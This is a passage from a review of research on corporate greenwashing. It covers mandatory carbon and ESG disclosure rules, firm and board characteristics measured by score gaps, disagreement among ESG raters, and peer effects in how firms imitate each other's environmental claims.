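Since 2013, UK companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) found that these companies' emissions fell by 8% relative to comparison firms. They calculated each company's emissions by adding up the independently verified figures that its factories and power stations filed with the registry of the EU's carbon market. Emissions per pound of sales also fell, by about 10%, so the companies weren't simply doing less business. Their gross profit margins did not change significantly.

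The size of the effect is surprising because each plant's emissions were already public before 2013, so anybody could have added up a company's total. More than two-thirds of the UK companies also reported voluntarily to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects emissions data. The new rule mainly put a single total where shareholders and journalists would see it, which Downar and colleagues compare to a pillory.

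Some of the fall may not have helped the climate. The registry covers only plants in Europe, so a company could have moved production elsewhere. It could also have closed its own generator and bought electricity, which lowers its direct emissions but may not lower the total. Deng, Hung and Wang (2024) point out in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* that the rule also leaves out emissions from purchased goods. A company that starts buying parts it used to make will therefore report lower emissions, even if making them causes just as much pollution.

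Emissions also fell in the United States after large plants had to start reporting them to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to a 2019 study by Tomar that Downar and colleagues describe. But Tomar had to estimate what the plants emitted before the rule, whereas the European registry used the same verified method throughout.

Lower emissions don't necessarily mean less greenwashing. A company that cuts its emissions by 8% and starts advertising a 20% cut has become both cleaner and more misleading. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Reporting on Greenwashing* (Grewal, Richardson and Wang, 2022) studied firms' claims directly. According to *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct* (Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues, 2026), that study found that the UK rule reduced greenwashing because firms faced closer scrutiny and greater legal and reputational risk. The two UK studies suggest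 that compulsory reporting can improve both what firms do and what they say. But the rule covers only certain figures, and managers still choose most of the words around them.

### The EU's reporting directive

The EU passed a directive in 2014 that required large listed firms to report on environmental, social and anti-corruption matters from 2017. The directive increased disclosure in Italy, Portugal and Hungary, according to studies cited by Aboud, Saleh and Eliwa in *Does mandating ESG reporting reduce ESG decoupling?* More disclosure could mean more honesty or more window dressing, so Aboud and colleagues looked at the gap between firms' disclosure and their performance, using 3,020 yearly observations. The gap narrowed after the directive passed and narrowed further once it took effect.

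If disclosure rose and the gap still narrowed, performance scores must have risen faster. For example, if a firm's disclosure score rises from 50 to 60 and its performance score from 40 to 55, the gap shrinks from 10 to 5. The firm may have improved, but if raters rely on its reports, its performance score could also rise just because it reported a ten-year-old recycling scheme for the first time.

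They found that the strength of a country's enforcement system made no detectable difference to the directive's effect. This fits poorly with the theory that weak regulation is the main driver of greenwashing. If firms greenwash because they expect no penalty, a new rule should work best where penalties are most likely. But the EU gave governments no official enforcement guidance, so even countries with strong systems may have done little to enforce the directive.

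The effect was also smaller in industries that Aboud and colleagues class as controversial. One would expect a larger effect there if weak rules mainly helped firms with bad records look good, though a controversial industry isn't necessarily a polluting one. Firms whose reports were already independently audited also changed less. That result fits the theory better, because an audit leaves less for a new law to correct.

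The comparison with American firms is also difficult because the US federal government began to loosen its climate policy in 2017, the year the directive took effect. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from changes in the United States.

### More accusations after stricter rules

Akyildirim and colleagues found that firms were more likely to face accusations of misleading communication after their countries made ESG reporting compulsory. They used RepRisk's records for 7,939 firms in 53 countries, excluding banks and utilities. One incident they describe involved Ryanair, which had called itself "Europe's greenest and cleanest airline". In 2019, the BBC reported that a campaign group had ranked the airline among Europe's ten largest emitters.

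In an average year, 3.9% of firms faced such an accusation, so a rise of 1.1 percentage points is more than a quarter of the usual rate. But accusations can rise while greenwashing falls, as in this invented example.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that mislead people | 100 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 |
| Share of them that outsiders expose | 39% | 62.5% |
| Firms accused | 39 | 50 |

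Akyildirim and colleagues think the rules mainly made greenwashing easier to detect. Accusations rose most among large firms and firms that financial analysts follow, and in countries with strong institutions, free media and active campaign groups. If the rules had led firms to mislead people more, accusations should have risen most where scrutiny was weakest. Share prices also fell further after an accusation once reporting was compulsory, which suggests investors found the accusations more credible.

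This evidence makes better detection a likely explanation for the rise, but greenwashing may also have increased. Large, closely watched firms are under more pressure to look green, so they may have made more claims of every kind. The rise also appeared among firms that already published sustainability reports, not only among those that had just started.

Accusations also increased in areas that the new rules didn't cover. If a rule covers only environmental data, a journalist can't use the new figures to check a claim about working conditions. Part of the rise must therefore come from greater public attention rather than easier checking. Either way, a count of accusations has the same weakness as the Federal Trade Commission's count of cases.

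### Pollution control in China

Rules against pollution can increase greenwashing if nobody checks what firms say. In *Going green or greenwashing?*, Peng, Anderson and colleagues studied Chinese listed companies as the government introduced its national air-quality monitoring network in stages. Greenwashing increased in the short run, which they attribute to limited monitoring and enforcement. A plausible explanation is that the network drew attention to dirty air without showing which factory had caused it, so nearby firms had more reason to look clean but outsiders had little new evidence against any one of them.

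China's 2015 environmental protection law introduced tougher penalties for polluters. Some researchers have found that greenwashing rose among the affected firms, and others that it fell. Both are possible in principle. Heavier penalties give a polluter a reason to clean up, which would narrow the gap between its claims and its record. They also give it a reason to reassure officials and investors, and it can publish a report to do so long before it has installed new equipment.

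### Comparing countries

Researchers have also compared countries with stronger and weaker regulation, though such comparisons are less reliable than natural experiments.

*Environmental policy and stakeholder engagement* (Keresztúri, Berlinger and Lublóy) studied 1,218 large and medium-sized listed firms in 23 developed economies from 2008 to 2020. A firm counted as a greenwasher if its environmental rating rose in a year when it was responsible for serious environmental damage, provided that a court or regulator had established its responsibility or the firm had admitted it. About 7% of firms met this test at least once. They included 19 of the 47 energy companies but none of the 128 information technology companies. The measure counts only firms that caused damage, so the high figure for energy can't show that polluters are more dishonest than other firms.

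Keresztúri and colleagues found no significant relation between the quality of national regulation and greenwashing (p = 0.398). This is weak evidence against the theory, for three reasons. Their index measures a government's general ability to make sound policy, not its rules on environmental claims. Their model also relies on changes within each country, and the quality of regulation in a rich country seldom changes much in 13 years. Finally, better regulators hold more polluters responsible, which raises the number counted as greenwashers on this measure and could hide a deterrent effect.

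Keresztúri and colleagues found less greenwashing where recycling rates were higher. They treat recycling as a sign of public concern for the environment and conclude that this concern deters greenwashing. But they used statistical estimates to fill in missing values in more than two-thirds of their observations. Without those observations, the result is no longer significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.076).

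A study of 6,944 companies in 15 countries between 2009 and 2023 reached a different conclusion about regulation. In *Legal Constraint*, a summary of their research, Ben Abdallah and Saïdane report that firms greenwash less where the rules are strict. They also found that the firms most likely to embellish are those just short of an environmental benchmark, such as an industry standard or their own past performance. Such a firm needs only a small exaggeration to appear successful. This result resembles Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that middling firms are the most tempted to hide bad news, and it doesn't fit the view that greenwashers are the worst polluters in their industries.

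### Talking green to head off regulation

The threat of regulation can lead firms to greenwash. An oil company's wells and pipelines would lose value if governments forced a move away from fossil fuels, so the company benefits if voters believe it is already solving the problem. Kubinec and Mahajan (2025), in *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, call this political greenwashing, as opposed to consumer greenwashing, which helps sell products. Weak rules on advertising make both kinds less risky for firms, and the prospect of strict rules on pollution makes the political kind more valuable.

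Kubinec and Mahajan looked for political greenwashing in English-language advertisements that Meta classes as political or about social issues. They combined the judgements of human coders and language models with keyword searches to score each advertisement. The companies that climate regulation would affect most were the most likely to run such advertisements. Many of the advertisements came from organisations that didn't disclose their links to the fossil fuel industry.

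Advertisers aimed this material at left-leaning communities where fossil fuel companies had assets, and showed little sign of trying to change opinion nationally. One would expect this from a company trying to protect a particular pipeline from a local decision. Companies' ordinary reasons for advertising near their plants, such as recruiting staff, wouldn't explain why the advertisers favoured left-leaning places.

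Kubinec and Mahajan acknowledge that their research design doesn't establish cause and effect. They also studied only advertisements about political and social issues, so their results can't show how common political greenwashing is compared with consumer greenwashing. Researchers could test the motive more directly by checking whether the advertisements increase before a permit decision and stop after it. Kim and Lyon found that electric utilities overstated their emissions cuts more when they were growing, and so needed more permits. This suggests that regulators can be an audience for greenwashing as well as a check on it.

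### Newer laws on environmental claims

Regulators have become more active since Delmas and Burbano wrote. Kubinec and Mahajan list several cases from 2023 and 2024, including a European Commission investigation of 20 airlines and a civil action by Australia's securities regulator against the fund manager Vanguard. Several governments have also passed laws that directly regulate environmental claims.

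| Place | Change in the law |
|---|---|
| EU | From 27 September 2026, a directive on empowering consumers bans vague claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the seller can show excellent environmental performance. It also bans claims that a product is carbon neutral because of offsets. |
| UK | Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. |
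| Canada | Since June 2024, companies have needed evidence for environmental claims. The amended law also required them to support claims about a whole business with an internationally recognised method, a requirement that the government proposed to remove in November 2025. |

The EU's proposed Green Claims Directive would have gone further by requiring independent verifiers to check many environmental claims before companies could use them. In June 2025, the European Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the final negotiations stopped.

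These laws are a more direct test of the theory than reporting rules, but most are too recent for researchers to have measured their effects. Canada provides an early example of companies withdrawing claims. When its law changed in June 2024, the Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands producers, removed the content of its website and said the new rules had created uncertainty.

The removal could mean that the law stopped misleading advertising, or that it led to greenhushing, a risk that Delmas and Burbano saw in stricter rules. Researchers could examine archived copies of Canadian companies' websites to see whether the removed claims were accurate, and use similar American companies as a comparison. If Canada relaxes its rules, they could also check which claims come back.

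## Firm, board and executive characteristics

Firms subject to the same laws still differ in how much they overstate their environmental records. To explain why, researchers usually calculate a score gap for each firm and test whether it varies with the firm's size, finances, board or chief executive. Commercial data make such studies easy to run, but few of the findings have held up under a different measure.

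### How the score gap works

The formula compares a firm with its peers, often the other firms in its industry:

score gap = (disclosure score − peers' average) ÷ standard deviation − (performance score − peers' average) ÷ standard deviation

The first half uses the average and standard deviation of disclosure scores, and the second half uses those of performance scores. In this invented industry, disclosure scores average 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and performance scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 20.

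| | Disclosure | Performance | Calculation | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 50 | 50 | 1.0 − (−0.5) | +1.5 |
| Firm B | 35 | 70 | −0.5 − 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Firm A after cutting its pollution | 50 | 70 | 1.0 − 0.5 | +0.5 |

On this measure, firm A greenwashes and firm B understates its achievements. When firm A cuts its pollution, its gap falls by two-thirds even though it publishes the same information as before. Anything that improves a firm's performance will therefore look like a deterrent to greenwashing. Firm A's gap would also fall if its rivals published more and firm A changed nothing.

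The average gap in a group of peers is always zero, so some firms will look like greenwashers even in an industry where every firm is honest. The measure can therefore only rank firms, not estimate how common greenwashing is.

A regression then estimates how much the gap varies with one trait, holding the other traits in the model constant.

### Directors, owners and foreign listings

Yu, Luu and Chen (2020), in *Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures*, applied this method to 1,925 large non-financial companies in 47 countries and territories from 2012 to 2016. They took disclosure scores from Bloomberg and performance scores from Asset4, another data provider. Both scores cover social and governance matters as well as the environment. They standardised the scores across the sample, then subtracted the sector's average gap from each company's gap.

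The table converts their main estimates into one-standard-deviation differences, except for foreign listing. The gap itself has a standard deviation of 0.79.

| Difference between companies | Difference in score gap |
|---|---|
| Share of independent directors is 27 percentage points higher | −0.23 |
| Share of stock held by institutional investors is 29 points higher | −0.11 |
| Company also lists its shares abroad | −0.14 |
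| Home country scores 14 points better out of 100 on corruption | −0.08 |
| Home country has weaker political rights | −0.09 |
| Board is larger | None detected |

The largest difference is for independent directors, who are meant to have no ties to management. Yu and colleagues describe it as 0.85% less greenwashing for each 1% increase in independent directors, but a percentage change has no clear meaning here because the gap they use to measure greenwashing averages about zero.

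Yu and colleagues conclude that scrutiny deters greenwashing, whether it comes from outside directors, investors, foreign regulators or the public. Their result for political rights doesn't fit this conclusion, because people with stronger rights should find it easier to complain about a misleading company. They suggest that companies in freer countries also have more freedom to lobby and to promote a green image. That may be true, but they offered this explanation after predicting the opposite result.

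The finding on directors has a more basic problem because the performance score includes governance, and raters generally regard independent directors as good governance. A company that appoints more of them can therefore raise its score and narrow its gap without changing its environmental claims or its pollution.

Differences between countries make this worse. Japanese companies averaged 11 out of 100 for governance and South Korean ones 13, compared with 51 for the whole sample. Japanese boards have traditionally consisted mostly of the company's own managers. The model includes some features of each country but doesn't give each country its own baseline, so part of the result may come from comparing Japanese companies with the rest. Researchers could check this by removing governance from both scores and comparing each company only with others in its own country.

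Institutional investors could also be choosing companies that already have smaller gaps, rather than causing the gaps to shrink. Many funds use ESG ratings to choose shares. If they buy highly rated companies, those companies will have both more institutional owners and smaller gaps, even if the funds never question the companies' claims.

### Who chooses the board

Keresztúri and colleagues describe the evidence on board characteristics as inconclusive. Some researchers have found that firms with more independent directors greenwash more, the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found. Both findings are plausible, because independent directors have less reason to protect management but also know less about the factories and depend on managers for their figures.

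The evidence on women directors is no clearer. An article from the business school IMD reports that firms with independent and more gender-diverse boards care more about moral legitimacy, and suggests that investors consider board make-up when judging whether a firm's claims match its actions. But firms don't appoint directors at random. A company that already takes its environmental record seriously may be quicker to appoint women, which would link diverse boards to less greenwashing even if the directors had no influence on it. A company that has just had a scandal may bring in outsiders to restore trust, which would likewise link independent boards to more greenwashing.

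Laws that require companies to appoint women to their boards could provide better evidence, because researchers could compare companies that had to change their boards with similar companies that already met the quota.

### Size and cash

Large firms tend to get higher disclosure scores because they have more staff to write reports and more people asking for data. If their performance scores aren't higher by the same amount, the gap between the two scores will be larger than at small firms, even if large firms are no less honest.

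Studies disagree on whether larger companies greenwash more. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between a company's assets and its gap, and their estimate is slightly negative or slightly positive depending on which other variables are in the model. They studied only large companies, so they could easily have missed a difference between large and small ones. *Determinants and forecasting of corporate greenwashing behavior* examines members of the STOXX Europe 600, a share index, and finds more greenwashing among larger companies. Greenwashing was also more common in consumer-related industries, as one would expect if companies do it to attract shoppers.

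The European study also found that both low-rated and high-rated companies were more likely to greenwash than those in between. Only the low-rated group fits the usual picture of a polluter that claims to be green. The pattern is the reverse of Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that firms with middling reputations are the most tempted to greenwash, though an ESG rating is only a rough guide to what the public expects of a firm. Subtracting performance to calculate a score gap can't by itself explain the result for the high-rated group, because it tends to make the gap fall as performance rises.

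A lack of money could make a firm more or less likely to greenwash. A firm that can't afford cleaner equipment may turn to cheap green claims instead, but Delmas and Burbano point out that a profitable firm can more easily survive a scandal. In the European study, companies that held more of their assets in cash greenwashed more, which seems to support the second explanation. But firms also build up cash when they have trouble borrowing, so a large cash reserve doesn't prove that a firm is financially unconstrained. Yu and colleagues found no consistent relation between the gap and either debt or a company's ability to pay its short-term bills.

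### Chief executives and their pay

If chief executives were a major cause of greenwashing, their traits should help predict which firms do it. *Unveiling internal drivers of corporate greenwashing* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this using machine-learning models and data on Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2023. The data covered each company's finances, governance, chief executive and chairman. Finances and governance predicted greenwashing better than the traits of either leader.

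The best models were XGBoost and LightGBM, which build a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Unlike an ordinary linear regression, these models can capture an effect of debt that appears only in small firms, or only above a certain level of debt. To see which variables mattered, Song and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the variables according to how much each one moved it. They found that total assets had a key role.

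Prediction doesn't establish cause, however. If large firms get higher disclosure scores, a model can use total assets to predict the disclosure half of a score gap without capturing anything about deception. The weak result for chief executives also doesn't show that they are unimportant. A database can record an executive's age or years in the job, but not honesty or the habits of thought that Delmas and Burbano describe. It may also miss the power of a dominant chief executive, who can override the board whatever the company's formal structure.

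Greenwashing may also serve managers' own interests at shareholders' expense. Some finance researchers have found that firms that greenwash more are less likely to force out their chief executives and more likely to tie executive pay to environmental performance. The link with pay could arise because an environmental bonus tempts managers to exaggerate, or because a firm that wants to look green introduces the bonus to help its image.

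The choice of bonus target also matters. Suppose a chief executive earns an extra $1 million if the firm's ESG rating rises from 60 to 70. Publishing a few missing policies may raise the rating faster than rebuilding a factory. In *Aggregate Confusion*, a study of ESG ratings, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) warn that executives may optimise for one agency's rating while neglecting other important ESG issues. The gap between a firm's disclosure and performance scores could miss this behaviour, because it won't change if the new publications raise both scores by the same number of standard deviations.

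### Earnings management

Managers who overstate the firm's environmental record might also overstate its profit. Firms adjust reported profit for income they have not yet received and costs they have not yet paid, and managers have some freedom in estimating these adjustments. Accounting researchers predict the normal size of the adjustments from a firm's finances and treat any difference from the prediction as a sign of earnings management. For example, if a model predicts adjustments of $50 million and the firm books $70 million, the extra $20 million is suspicious.

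In *Two Essays on Corporate Greenwashing and Financial Reporting Quality*, a master's thesis on US listed firms from 2003 to 2024, Qiu (2026) found that firms with larger score gaps had more of these unexplained adjustments. Managers willing to mislead in one report may well do so in another. But Qiu also found larger gaps among firms with more conservative accounting, which recognises losses sooner than gains. Other researchers have found that conservative accounting restrains earnings management, so dividing managers into honest and dishonest doesn't explain both results.

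Qiu argues that strict rules govern financial reports but only loose ones govern sustainability reports, so a firm that is careful in its financial reports can still be careless in its sustainability reports. This argument explains the result on conservative accounts better than the result on earnings management.

The link between score gaps and earnings management was stronger among firms with diverse boards and firms audited by one of the four largest accounting firms, which Qiu had not expected. Diverse boards and reputable auditors may do little to restrain greenwashing or earnings management. Large, visible firms may also be more likely to have such boards and auditors, and their higher disclosure scores widen the gap.

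### Raters that disagree

A score gap depends heavily on which agency supplies the performance score. Berg and colleagues compared six rating agencies' ESG scores for the same 924 firms. The correlation between two agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. By comparison, credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

To find out why the ESG agencies disagree, Berg and colleagues sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories. They found that 56% of the disagreement came from agencies measuring the same thing differently. One agency might judge a firm's treatment of its workers by how many leave, and another by how many sue it. Another 38% came from agencies covering different topics, and only 6% from the weights they gave each topic. An agency that rated a firm highly in one category also tended to rate it highly in others.

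Subtracting one score from another makes the problem worse. Good performers tend to disclose more, so the two scores overlap a good deal, and the subtraction removes the overlap. If *d* is the correlation between disclosure and performance, and *p* is the correlation between two agencies' performance scores, then the correlation between the two resulting score gaps is

(1 − 2*d* + *p*) ÷ (2 − 2*d*).

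The spread of gaps in Yu and colleagues' sample implies that *d* is about 0.69. If *p* is 0.54 and both agencies' scores are equally correlated with disclosure, the correlation between the two gaps is only 0.26. A researcher who switched agencies would therefore get a largely different list of greenwashers.

Random disagreement among the agencies would mostly make results less precise. Disagreement is more harmful when an agency's errors are related to the trait under study. The agencies agree least on governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, and Yu and colleagues' strongest finding, which concerns boards, relies on one agency's governance scores.

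### Other measures and other countries

Much of this research covers only China. Like Song and colleagues, Li, He and Li (2024) used Chinese data, in their case from heavily polluting industries. The state owns many large Chinese companies, and campaigners and journalists have less freedom to expose them than in Europe or the United States. Boards that have no effect on greenwashing in China might have more effect in countries where outsiders can use the information boards demand.

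Text-based measures of greenwashing avoid commercial disclosure scores, but some still use performance ratings. *DeepGreen* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to read 9,369 annual reports that 3,123 Chinese companies published between 2021 and 2023. The model picked out environmental terms and judged whether each referred to real action or was symbolic. The paper counts a company as a greenwasher if its share of terms backed by action is above average but its environmental rating is below average. About 23% of company-year observations met this test.

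These companies were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than others to receive an environmental penalty, in a sample where about half of all companies received one each year. The result suggests that the measure detects a real difference between companies, but that difference may only be poor environmental performance, since every flagged company has a below-average rating. Comparing flagged companies with equally low-rated ones would show whether the text adds information beyond the rating. The measure also misses companies whose reports contain only slogans, because none of their terms would count as backed by action, even though Xu and colleagues describe piling up symbolic statements as greenwashing.

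*DeepGreen* compares how strongly greenwashing is linked to penalties in different kinds of company, but it doesn't test whether particular boards, executives or finances lead to greenwashing. The link was about as strong in companies with good governance ratings as in those with poor ones. It was absent among the largest companies, though this result is based on only 374 observations. It could also mean that regulators treat large companies more leniently, rather than that large companies greenwash less.

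The evidence is stronger for foreign listing than for the other traits. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, whose measure does not use ESG ratings, also found that companies listed abroad disclose less selectively. This agreement makes the association more credible, but neither study shows that foreign listing itself reduces greenwashing.

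## Peer effects and imitation of competitors

A firm may exaggerate its environmental record because its rivals do, regardless of its own board, finances or pollution. Researchers call this a peer effect, and it is why Delmas and Burbano count competitors among the drivers of greenwashing. There is fairly good evidence that American companies follow one another's social and environmental practices. The evidence that greenwashing itself spreads from firm to firm is newer, comes largely from China and is harder to interpret.

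### Three ways claims could spread

The simplest mechanism is imitation under uncertainty. A manager writing a firm's first sustainability report may not know what regulators will accept or what readers expect. Copying a respected competitor's report saves time but can repeat its exaggerations.

Competition can have the same effect on managers who know exactly what they are doing. If one airline calls itself the greenest and wins passengers, the others lose sales until they make similar claims. Firms that compete for the same investors face the same pressure.

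Managers may also fear that their firm will stand out if it says nothing. If nine out of ten firms in an industry have a climate target, investors may suspect that the tenth has something to hide, whereas they would learn nothing from its lack of a target if no other firm had one. Greenhushing could spread this way too, since a firm may drop its claims once its rivals stop making theirs.

These mechanisms should produce different patterns. Imitation under uncertainty should be strongest among inexperienced firms, while competitive imitation should be strongest among firms that sell to the same customers. Fear of staying silent should matter most once a claim has become common.

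### Why a correlation with the industry proves little

Outside pressure on competing firms can make their disclosure rise together, just as imitation would. For example, two cement makers in a Chinese province might each publish a long environmental report the year after the province announces stricter inspections, even if neither has read the other's.

Alves (2020), in *Social Networks and Corporate Social Responsibility*, describes this problem and a second one. Firms in a group affect one another simultaneously, so it is hard to tell whether a firm is responding to its peers' decisions or to something else about them, such as rising profits.

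The distinction matters for policy because real peer effects multiply other pressures. For example, if investors' demands directly led every firm to exaggerate by 10 points, and each firm added 0.4 points for every point its peers added, exaggeration would rise by 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. Stopping a few firms from exaggerating would then also restrain the rest, but it would have no effect on them if firms were only reacting to the same demands.

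Hu, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Intra-industry peer effect in corporate environmental information disclosure*, scored 477 listed Chinese companies in heavily polluting industries on 13 kinds of environmental disclosure from 2015 to 2019, with a maximum score of 26 points. When the average score of the other companies in an industry was one point higher, a company's own score the following year was 0.26 points higher.

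Because the model uses the previous year's average, a company's latest report can't have influenced its peers' scores. But a common cause is still possible. The model adjusts for permanent differences between companies, not for changes that affect all of them in a given year. The Chinese government was steadily tightening its environmental requirements, so scores could have risen together without any copying.

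Companies also followed their peers more closely in provinces whose government reports gave more space to the environment. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that official pressure encourages imitation, but it could equally have acted on each company directly.

### Following influence through directors

A better approach is to use an instrument, which is something that changes the peers' behaviour but can affect the firm only through them. Some researchers use movements in a peer's share price that market and industry trends don't explain. Alves used the peers of a firm's peers as the instrument.

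The study covers about 3,000 of the largest listed US companies from 2001 to 2016. Two companies count as peers if they share a director, or if any of their leaders have worked or studied together or held active roles in the same club or charity. A company's score depends on how many strengths the rating agency MSCI credits it with in the areas of environment, employees, community relations and diversity.

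Suppose a bank shares a director with a chemical company but has no direct connection to that company's competitor. If the competitor expands its social programmes, the chemical company may do the same to keep up. If the bank then expands its own programmes, the influence most likely came through the shared director.

Alves estimates that when the average score of a company's peers rises by one standard deviation, the company's own score rises by 0.437 standard deviations, or 16% for an average company. Such a rise in the peer average would be very large, since the average company had 66 peers in 2009 and all would have to improve at once. When Alves looked only at connections between directors, the effect was 20.8% for social matters and 4.5% for the environment, possibly because staff diversity concerns companies in every industry, whereas a bank can learn little from a chemical company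 about toxic waste.

The method fails if some unnoticed event affects the bank and both chemical companies at once. Alves adjusted for changes in each industry, region and state in each year, and found no effect after assigning companies invented connections. Tests using directors' deaths and close shareholder votes gave similar results.

In a footnote, Alves reports no peer effect in "concerns", the harmful practices that MSCI records. This matters more for greenwashing than the paper's headline figure, because companies seem to adopt their peers' good practices without changing their own harmful ones. A company that starts a recycling programme because its peers have one, while its factories pollute as before, can publicise the programme and leave out the pollution. That would be greenwashing under Lyon and Maxwell's definition, although Alves did not examine what companies claimed.

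Ma, Shi and Zhang (2024), in *Social Networks and Corporate Environmental Policy*, compared only the environmental ratings of pairs of companies, drawn from 1,400 US companies between 2009 and 2019. They counted four types of connection between the companies' directors: current jobs, past jobs, education and other activities. For each additional type of connection, the difference between the two companies' ratings was about 2.8% smaller.

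Companies with similar environmental policies may choose similar directors, which would produce the same result. Ma and colleagues therefore studied what happened after a director died. Two companies' ratings usually drifted further apart if the director had connected them than if not. The result did not hold in their most demanding test, which compared each pair with itself and used the following year's ratings.

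Unlike the previous two studies, *Peer effects of ESG greenwashing within board networks* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures greenwashing. It finds that greenwashing spreads between companies that share directors. The effect was stronger where corporate governance was weak, chief executives were overconfident or the law was poorly enforced.

The study also found that greenwashing brought companies higher share returns and cheaper debt at first, though the market reaction later turned negative. Directors involved in spreading it between companies tended to have higher pay and longer tenure. A director could therefore have a motive to take the practice to another board even if the shareholders eventually lost by it. However, the link with pay may instead arise because better-paid directors sit on the boards of larger companies, which are under more pressure to look green.

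### Competitors and neighbours

Shared directors connect companies in different industries, so studying them reveals little about competition for customers. *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Cao, Liang and Zhan, 2019) studied direct competitors, using close shareholder votes on social responsibility proposals. A company where a proposal wins 50.5% of the vote is probably similar to one where it wins 49.5%, but only the first proposal passes. If the first company's competitors then behave differently from the second's, the difference is unlikely to come from an industry trend.

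When a shareholder proposal narrowly passed and the company carried it out, its competitors adopted similar practices. Share prices fell more for competitors that would find it harder to catch up. This supports the competition explanation, because a company that was only copying a good idea would have no obvious reason to lose value when a rival adopted it first. But these practices were commitments that shareholders had voted on, and unsupported advertising slogans may not spread the same way.

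The evidence on how competitors influence greenwashing itself comes from China. Zhang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *A Study on the Industry Peer Effect of Corporate ESG Greenwashing Behavior*, examined listed industrial companies from 2012 to 2022. They report that companies outside the leading group copy their industry's benchmark firms, and that companies in highly competitive industries greenwash to keep their market position.

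The score gap is hard to use in studies of peer effects because it averages zero within the group used to standardise it. If that group is an industry of 11 firms, the rivals of a firm with a gap of +1.0 must average −0.1, even if no firm copied another. Standardising across all industries avoids this, but then a shock to one industry can again look like imitation.

Peers can also lead a company to greenwash less. China's industry ministry certifies some plants as "green factories", and *How Do Green Benchmarks Drive Broad Reductions in Corporate Greenwashing through Point-Specific Actions* (2026) uses these awards as a natural experiment with data from 2013 to 2023. After a company won certification, uncertified companies in the same industry and area greenwashed less. The paper attributes this partly to learning and partly to competition. However, officials may promote certification in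 places where they are also tightening inspections, in which case the inspections could explain the improvement.

### Who copies whom

Hu and colleagues split the companies by return on assets and by size to see whose disclosure each group followed. Each figure shows how many points a company's score rose when the previous year's average for the group in the column heading was one point higher. The average excludes the company itself.

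| Company doing the copying | Follows more profitable companies | Follows less profitable companies |
|---|---|---|
| More profitable | 0.178 | None detected |
| Less profitable | 0.272 | None detected |

| Company doing the copying | Follows large companies | Follows small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.228 | None detected |
| Small | None detected | None detected |

Companies thus appear to copy successful ones, as Zhang, Zhang and Yang found for greenwashing. The result for small companies is less clear than it looks, because their estimated response to other small companies (0.186) was close to the figure for large companies copying each other, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

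Other studies also find that large companies do much of the copying. Alves found stronger peer effects among large, well-connected companies, and companies with a board committee on social responsibility followed their peers two to three times as closely as those without one. Chen and colleagues found that greenwashing spread more readily to larger companies. These findings don't fit the idea that imitators are mainly small firms unsure of what to do. Inexperience still seems to matter, since in Hu and colleagues' data, companies listed for less than five years followed their industry about twice as closely as those listed longer.

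### When a competitor gets caught

Exposing one firm could make its rivals more careful or show them that the penalty is bearable. Ma and colleagues found signs of both. After mildly bad environmental news about one company, the environmental ratings of companies connected to it through directors fell. Ratings rose after severe news and did not detectably change after news of medium severity. They also rose when a connected company received an environmental penalty.

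Ma and colleagues conclude that managers imitate bad behaviour that goes unpunished and avoid behaviour that harms the firm responsible. If so, a regulator that exposes many firms but punishes few could encourage bad behaviour. But peers' ratings could also fall without any imitation, because a minor story about one company may reflect a problem they already share. The news also covered environmental conduct in general, and the outcome was a rating, so the study doesn't show how exposing greenwashing affects rivals' claims.

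Du (2015), in *How the Market Values Greenwashing?*, found that when Chinese companies were caught greenwashing, investors' reactions gave environmentally friendly firms a competitive advantage, while suspicion spread to other suspected wrongdoers. This would give clean firms more reason to publicise their records after a scandal and dirty firms more reason to keep quiet.

Customers may penalize a greenwashing firm's competitors too. *The spillover effect of greenwashing behaviours* reports an experiment in which greenwashing by one brand made people less willing to buy other brands' green products, partly because they came to see the whole industry as greenwashing. The effect was smaller for brands they already liked. Akbar, Ho and Truong similarly find that environmental and social incidents at one company reduce the value that others in its industry get from social responsibility.

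Such losses make all green claims less profitable, including true ones. The evolutionary model in *Why do firms choose to greenwash* combines this effect with an opposing one. As more firms in an industry greenwash, the public grows suspicious and detection becomes more likely, but firms that aren't caught save money, which tempts others to copy them. Exposure can therefore stop greenwashing from spreading or come too late to do so.

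A direct test would track rivals' claims. For example, researchers could compare other carmakers' advertisements for diesel and petrol cars before and after the Volkswagen scandal, and check whether any claims that disappeared had been true.

### Talk or real improvement

The American studies have the stronger designs, but they measure responsibility practices or ratings rather than honesty. Alves relies mainly on MSCI ratings, as do Ma and colleagues, but both found broadly similar results with other agencies' ratings, so an error by one agency is less likely to explain the findings.

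Much of the research on greenwashing and disclosure uses data from Chinese listed companies. Besides the work already described, *Peer effect in corporate environmental information disclosure* covers 449 of them, and *Digital Ripples in Industries* (2025) reports that companies greenwash less when their peers adopt digital technology. Chinese companies answer to officials who can present one firm as a model for others, so they may imitate each other for reasons that apply less elsewhere. Few studies have tested how far greenwashing spreads among European or American competitors.

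Some of what spreads between companies is a real change in environmental performance. Ma and colleagues found that connected companies' carbon emissions also became more alike, which advertising alone could not achieve, although this can happen because the cleaner company gets worse. Wang, Lin and Zhao, in *The impact of peer ESG disclosure on firms’ green innovation*, found that Chinese companies whose peers had higher ESG scores produced better green patents but were less efficient at innovation.

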